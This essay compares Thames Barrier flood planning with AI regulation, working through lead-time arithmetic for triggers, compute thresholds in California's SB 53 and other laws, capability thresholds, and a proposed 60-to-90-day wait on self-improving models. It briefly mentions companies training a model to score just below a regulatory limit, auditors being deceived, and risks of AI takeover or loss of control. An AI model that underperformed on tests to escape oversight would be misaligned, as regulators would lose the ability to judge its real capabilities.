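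The government could still gain time by using the Barrier less. The agency already plans to stop closing it for smaller river floods by 2035, and higher walls upstream would let it leave the gates open on more high tides. The agency could also shorten the work itself. It wants to secure land for a new barrier by 2050, and until it chooses an option, it will need rights to land for all of them. Those rights are expensive in an estuary where many people want to build, and most of the land may never hold a barrier. But without them, the land for an option might no longer be available when London needs it.

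For something that rises at a steady rate, the rule is simple:

trigger level = failure level − yearly rise × lead time

Suppose a barrier fails after 40 centimetres of sea-level rise and replacing it takes 30 years. If the sea rises by 4 millimetres a year, planners must decide to replace the barrier by the time the sea has risen 28 centimetres. If it rises by 8 millimetres a year, they must decide by 16 centimetres. This trigger level depends on how fast the sea is rising, so planners who keep it fixed while the rise accelerates will act too late.

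### A trigger at one twenty-third of the danger

AI capability, by some measures, doubles at regular intervals instead of rising by a fixed amount. The rule then becomes:

trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

If an ability doubles every four months, as the AI 2027 team assumed for the length of tasks, and a law takes 18 months, there are four and a half doublings between the trigger and the danger:

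2^(18 ÷ 4) = 2^4.5 = 22.6

The trigger must therefore be set at about one twenty-third of the dangerous level. If a government considered AI dangerous once it could complete 80-hour tasks, it would have to start work on the law when AI could complete 3.5-hour tasks. The trigger would be at about one seventh of the dangerous level under METR's slowest estimate of the trend, and about one seventieth under its fastest.

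Infrequent measurement adds to the delay. If testers publish results every six months, AI could pass the trigger the day after a test and nobody would notice until the next one. In the worst case, the government then needs 24 months, which is six doublings, so the trigger falls to one sixty-fourth.

Legislators will find it hard to act on such a trigger, because AI will still look harmless at that point. The trigger may also be a false alarm. If progress then slows and each doubling takes a year, AI reaches the dangerous level after four and a half years, and the law is ready three years early. That may do little harm if the law only requires testing, but a ban could do much more.

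A government has a much easier choice if it passes the law in advance and leaves only its activation for later. If activation takes two months, it can set the trigger at 71 percent of the dangerous level, where the evidence of danger is far stronger. Like securing land for a barrier or building foundations for a higher wall, passing the law early requires some commitment now but lets people wait longer before making the larger one.

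### What the Thames has and AI lacks

Most of these methods rely on slow change. In the five years between the agency's checks, the sea rises by about 2 centimetres at the recent rate. In the same period, an ability that doubled every four months would grow about 33,000-fold. People planning for AI would need reviews every few months and measures that can start within weeks, which rules out much of what governments normally do.

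They also have much less history to learn from. The tide record at Southend goes back to 1911, and the agency still needed decades of data to show that the rise was accelerating. METR's longest trend starts in 2019. Even several decades can be too short when an indicator varies a lot from year to year, as the Barrier closures and river flows do.

An agreed scale helps keep the record useful. A centimetre is the same today as it was in 1911, whereas METR's change of tasks in January 2026 raised its estimate for GPT-5 by more than half even though the model hadn't changed. Estimates for the Thames are also revised. The agency lowered its estimate of today's storm-tide level, which by itself would have allowed a later deadline for the downstream walls. But this was a better estimate of the same quantity, while AI researchers still disagree about which quantity to measure.

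London has only a limited advantage in having one responsible authority, because the Environment Agency maintains just 12 percent of the estuary's fixed defences, or 39 percent by length. Other organisations and landowners maintain the rest. In London, an 1879 law lets the agency do the work itself and bill the owner. Outside London, it has no express power to force owners to maintain their walls. Still, one public body measures the water, runs the Barrier and revises the plan. With AI, a nonprofit may do the measuring, companies own the systems and much of the data, and several governments would have to act.

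Unlike the sea, an AI company can also react to the plan. If it knows a certain test score will bring regulation, it can hold back a model or train it to score just below the limit.

Published proposals for AI already use parts of these methods. Sarma and colleagues want planners to revise their slow-progress scenarios once AI does more than half of AI research. In assumption-based planning, that threshold is a signpost. To make it part of a pathway, a government would have to attach a specific measure to it, estimate how long that measure takes, and lower the threshold to allow for that time. The reduction could be large, because automated research might itself shorten the doubling time.

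Vitalik Buterin's trigger for reconsidering a slowdown is unemployment above 25 percent. Unemployment has an agreed scale and a long record, so it would make a good trigger for income support. But it is a poor trigger for preventing an AI takeover, because firms may take years to replace staff with systems that are already dangerous. The Thames planners avoid this delay by monitoring water levels, which rise before houses flood.

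## AI laws and company rules that depend on a threshold

London's planners can work out fairly directly from the water level how much danger the walls face. AI laws have triggers too, but most legislators have based them on training compute, which is a less direct measure of danger. A developer that uses more than a certain number of operations to train a model takes on legal duties. Such a law ties a policy to a driver and skips the capability between them in the chain, so it relies on the assumption that models trained with more compute are more capable and therefore more dangerous.

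### Four laws and their lines

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The European Union regulates the models more directly.

| Law | Who or what it covers | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of a model above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
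| New York, RAISE Act | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers, on the Californian pattern | Similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, whatever the developer's revenue | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

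*AI 2027* gives GPT-4's training compute as about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. California's threshold is about five times that, and the EU's is half of it.

The EU treats its threshold as a presumption. The developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose the risks the law addresses, and the European Commission can designate a model below it that is just as capable. California has no such procedure, so its definition covers all models above 10²⁶ operations and no others.

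The revenue threshold reflects a different assumption, about which companies can afford the paperwork, and has little to do with danger. A company that spends billions on one enormous model but has nothing to sell yet would escape most of the duties. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, though, developers that meet only the compute threshold must still publish a high-level transparency report.

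SB 53 mainly asks for information and, according to the same analysis, prescribes no particular standards. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, those that could cause more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of the law, describes the reasoning behind this. Legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait, so California first collects evidence for later laws. Under this approach, a badly placed threshold does limited damage to the companies above it, because a report is cheap. The bigger problem is that the state collects much less evidence about the models below it.

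### Claude models below California's line

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said the same that day. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, adds that some models used far less compute.

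Whether California's law still applies depends on whether a duty attaches to the developer or to the model. According to the California Department of Technology, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. If "most" of Anthropic's models are below the line, at least one is presumably above it, which is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. Because it also earns far more than $500 million a year, it is a large frontier developer. But its models below the line are not frontier models, so most of the law's requirements for models do not apply to them.

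| Duty under SB 53 | Does it apply to a Claude model below 10²⁶? |
|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Anthropic must have one, but it need only cover frontier models |
| Publish a report when releasing a model | No |
| Send the state summaries of the risks from using models inside the company | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | No, though the law encourages it |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Only partly, because the danger has to involve a frontier model unless the company has broken the law |

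The last row follows from SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk", which the National Law Review explains is limited to risks to which a frontier model materially contributes. If an efficient model below the frontier threshold helped someone kill a hundred people, the event would fall outside that definition, whoever had built the model.

According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on the compute threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, outside the regulation.

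A company could also remain entirely exempt from the law by keeping each of its models below the threshold. If one firm trains three excellent models with 8 × 10²⁵ operations each, and another trains a single mediocre model with 1.1 × 10²⁶, only the second is a frontier developer, even though the first has better models and used more than twice as much computing power in total.

### How quickly a compute line goes out of date

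Anthropic's explanation is better algorithms. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025, and the Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027, fifteen months later. Over that time the gain is:

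6^1.25 = 9.4

If the estimate is right, a developer could by then use about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to build a model that used to need 10²⁶. A model trained at California's threshold would be as capable as one that used to need about nine times as many operations, even though the threshold in the law had not changed.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations. By this arithmetic, that would roughly restore the original threshold, which would then go out of date at the same speed. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That is a reason to take the recommendation seriously, although the claim about efficiency also makes Anthropic's researchers look good.

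On 7 December 2026 California legislators introduced a bill, AB 1, with the lower threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who supports the bill, writes in *RTFB* that it would also place outside evaluators inside the companies. The department's yearly review produces only recommendations, so legislators would have to pass a new bill every time the threshold went out of date. They could instead write a formula into the law that lowers the threshold each year, but they would need to agree on how fast algorithms are improving, and the law might eventually cover anyone who trained a small model for a university.

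### The case for counting operations anyway

A developer can calculate training compute before the model exists. For most language models, a common rule of thumb is:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If a company plans another 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, and its lawyers know months in advance that SB 53 will apply. The company can't test what the model can do until the model exists, and by then employees may be using it and spies may be trying to steal it.

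The California Department of Technology has to consider this when it reviews the definitions, and it should prefer a threshold that developers can check before they train or deploy a model, that is simple, and that outsiders can verify. Training compute does very well on the first criterion and fairly well on the second.

It does worse on the third. AI companies usually keep secret how many operations they used to train a model, and Kaplan and McCandlish both report that outsiders had overestimated the number for Claude. One commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) had put several Claude Opus models at 3 × 10²⁶ operations, well above California's threshold, and now thinks that some of them were below the threshold. An official who relied on such estimates would have demanded reports that the law did not require. Inspectors could settle the question with access to the company's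 records, but most questions about capability can't be settled that way.

Compute still matters for AI progress as a whole, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is compatible with his other finding, because researchers need compute to run the thousands of experiments that lead to better algorithms. A threshold on the largest single training run doesn't count those experiments. Regulators could instead count everything a company spends on research, which would cover a firm that trained three efficient models.

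The Claude figures also bear on *AI 2040*, whose slowdown relies on governments tracking chips while researchers publish their algorithms. backslashN worries that unmonitored computers could soon be enough to train a dangerous model. In that scenario, a country might hide 1 percent of the world's AI computing power, the equivalent of 2.8 million H100 chips. An H100 performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in real training. The time to train a model of 10²⁶ operations would be:

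10²⁶ ÷ (2,800,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = about 89,000 seconds, or 25 hours

Nobody could coordinate so many hidden chips that well, but even a hundredth of them would finish in about fifteen weeks. The commenter replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that the important question is how much computing the dangerous abilities need. That is right, but nobody outside the companies knows the amount. If it falls every year, the slowdown in *AI 2040* has less time than *AI 2040* assumes.

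### Thresholds on what a model can do

An alternative is to set the threshold at the dangerous ability itself. Many AI companies do this in their safety frameworks, naming the ability in advance and deciding what safeguards a model that reaches it would need. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical training create and deploy biological or other weapons of mass destruction. SB 53 builds on this practice by requiring large frontier developers to describe how they define and assess such thresholds. The company decides at what point a model becomes dangerous, though the state sets the number that determines which models the framework must cover.

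Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns help with known weapons, and the company already treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached it. The higher one concerns new kinds of weapons. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable model, had not crossed it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that tests of this sort would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

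Testing is difficult even for the lower threshold. The Forum describes a test in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps towards a weapon, some with a model's help and some without, and the testers compare how many succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this type with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This result is only partly reassuring, because a trial of this size could miss even a doubling of the success rate. If 5 percent succeeded without AI and 10 percent with it, the expected result in two groups of about 76 people would be four successes against eight, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial, published in February 2026, tested models from the middle of 2025, so it is weak evidence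 about the models that people were using by the end of 2026.

No comparable trial could settle whether a model has reached the higher threshold. No group of novices can invent new weapons unaided, and the few experts who might be able to would have to invent one for the trial, which nobody wants. The company judging Mythos 5.2 therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, and it also wants to sell the model. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded research on such tests, supports rules that depend on capability but concluded that the tests were not on track to play the role people expect of them.

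Outside assessments can also be hard to check, because the company being assessed may remove evidence from the published version. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusual access to the company and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. Much of it also had several plausible interpretations. Readers of the published version therefore have to trust METR's judgement, as would a regulator without the same access.

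Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed pretraining loss as a measure between compute and capability. Kaplan explains that it shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Researchers often express it as perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Better algorithms improve the loss, so a limit based on it would still cover a model trained efficiently enough to stay below a compute threshold. Researchers can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't include reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how much they can help a hacker. Kaplan likes loss as a research tool but thinks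 a limit based on it would need other measures as well.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a threshold that applies to AI research itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlines legislation that would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators inside and outside the company would examine models, and the government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

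The wait of 60 to 90 days would slow progress more if research is already fast. If a company needs 180 days to build a new model with the help of the last one, the wait lengthens the cycle to between 240 and 270 days, so progress is at most a quarter to a third slower. If AI has shortened the cycle to 30 days, the wait lengthens it to between 90 and 120 days, and progress is up to three quarters slower. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait. Still, the rule conveniently has little effect while AI contributes little to research and a large effect once AI begins to improve itself. Unlike a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, it doesn't require anyone to predict when that will happen.

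A rule that imposes a wait on "much stronger" models needs to define that term. If the rule compares each model only with the previous one, a company could release ten models, each 10 percent better than the last on some agreed scale, without triggering the wait, although the tenth would be 2.6 times as good as the starting point (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). Legislators could prevent this by requiring each model to be compared with the last one that completed a wait.

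Somebody also has to check that the new model is not already in use. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their computers run, including which model it used and for what purpose, and that auditors verify the totals. They think this could also confirm that a company is observing a waiting period. They find the basic version too easy to cheat, but estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to deceive the auditors. That would be accurate enough for their main purpose of checking large shifts in computing power, such as a cut in the share used for capabilities research from 66 percent to 20 percent. It may be too imprecise to verify a waiting period, since a model might give its successor's designers good advice while using only a small part of a company's computing power.

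David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase means that companies shape the rules to suit themselves, usually to keep out competitors. The charge has some merit for mandatory assessments and resident evaluators, which a company with billions in revenue can afford more easily than a new rival. It applies less well to the wait, which holds back whoever has just built a much stronger model and gives everyone else two or three months to catch up. Anthropic might still gain if the law slowed a competitor more, and legislators have good reason to get the definition of "much stronger" from somebody who doesn't sell models.

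A second Californian bill of 7 December, SB 27, would make this kind of delay law and limit the share of their computing power that companies use for AI research. Mowshowitz supports it but admits that a year earlier, the risk that the scheme would be run badly or too aggressively would have been reason enough to oppose such a bill.

### Should a threshold act by itself?

A law with a numerical threshold is meant to apply automatically once the threshold is crossed. Sarma and colleagues would prefer that indicators prompt a review, because milestones such as AI passing professional examinations have changed policy so little. They also warn that yearly reviews will be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s. That warning applies to California, whose department reviews its definitions once a year.

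The history of ignored milestones can support the opposite conclusion. Nobody acted when AI passed a bar exam, but nobody had committed to act. The better argument for Sarma and colleagues' position is that such a commitment would have been a mistake. If Congress had decided in 2020 to halt AI development once a machine could pass the bar exam, development would have stopped in 2023, when the system that passed could not reliably look up a case.

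Committing in advance has three advantages. First, it saves time, which matters because of the lead-time rule that flood planners use. Second, it makes agreement easier. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises certain safeguards once a model reaches a certain ability, and Open Philanthropy points out that this suits people with very different beliefs about AI progress. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2050 gives up almost nothing by promising to act when it arrives, and the promise is then already in place for those who expect it in 2028. Third, it protects the decision from the pressures of the moment. In *AI 2027*, the committee that votes on a suspicious AI has a rival two months behind it and members who would lose power if they slowed down. A review held at that point would face the same pressures.

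Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Development would stop unless researchers had made enough progress, whereas in a review it continues unless officials find a reason to stop it. The promise still depends on the company's willingness to keep it. SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

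A trigger has to be more reliable when it sets off a more expensive policy. Suppose a danger would cost a billion dollars, and either a round of outside testing costing 10 million dollars or a temporary ban costing 800 million would prevent it.

Testing: 10 million ÷ 1 billion = 1 percent

Ban: 800 million ÷ 1 billion = 80 percent

Testing is worthwhile if the danger is real more than 1 percent of the times the trigger is met, and the ban only if it is real more than 80 percent of the time. Even after Anthropic's disclosure, training compute might well meet the 1 percent standard if legislators lower the threshold often enough, but nothing anyone can currently measure meets the 80 percent standard. If the danger were the loss of control over AI, the billion would be far too small and the ban would need much less certainty, which is largely what the two sides of this dispute disagree about.

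The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November that would make safety testing compulsory for all AI companies at every stage, from training to deployment. The state would also gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors, but it would have to decide when to use that power. Passing such a law in advance can't make a governor order a shutdown, and the record that Sarma and colleagues describe gives little reason to assume that one would.
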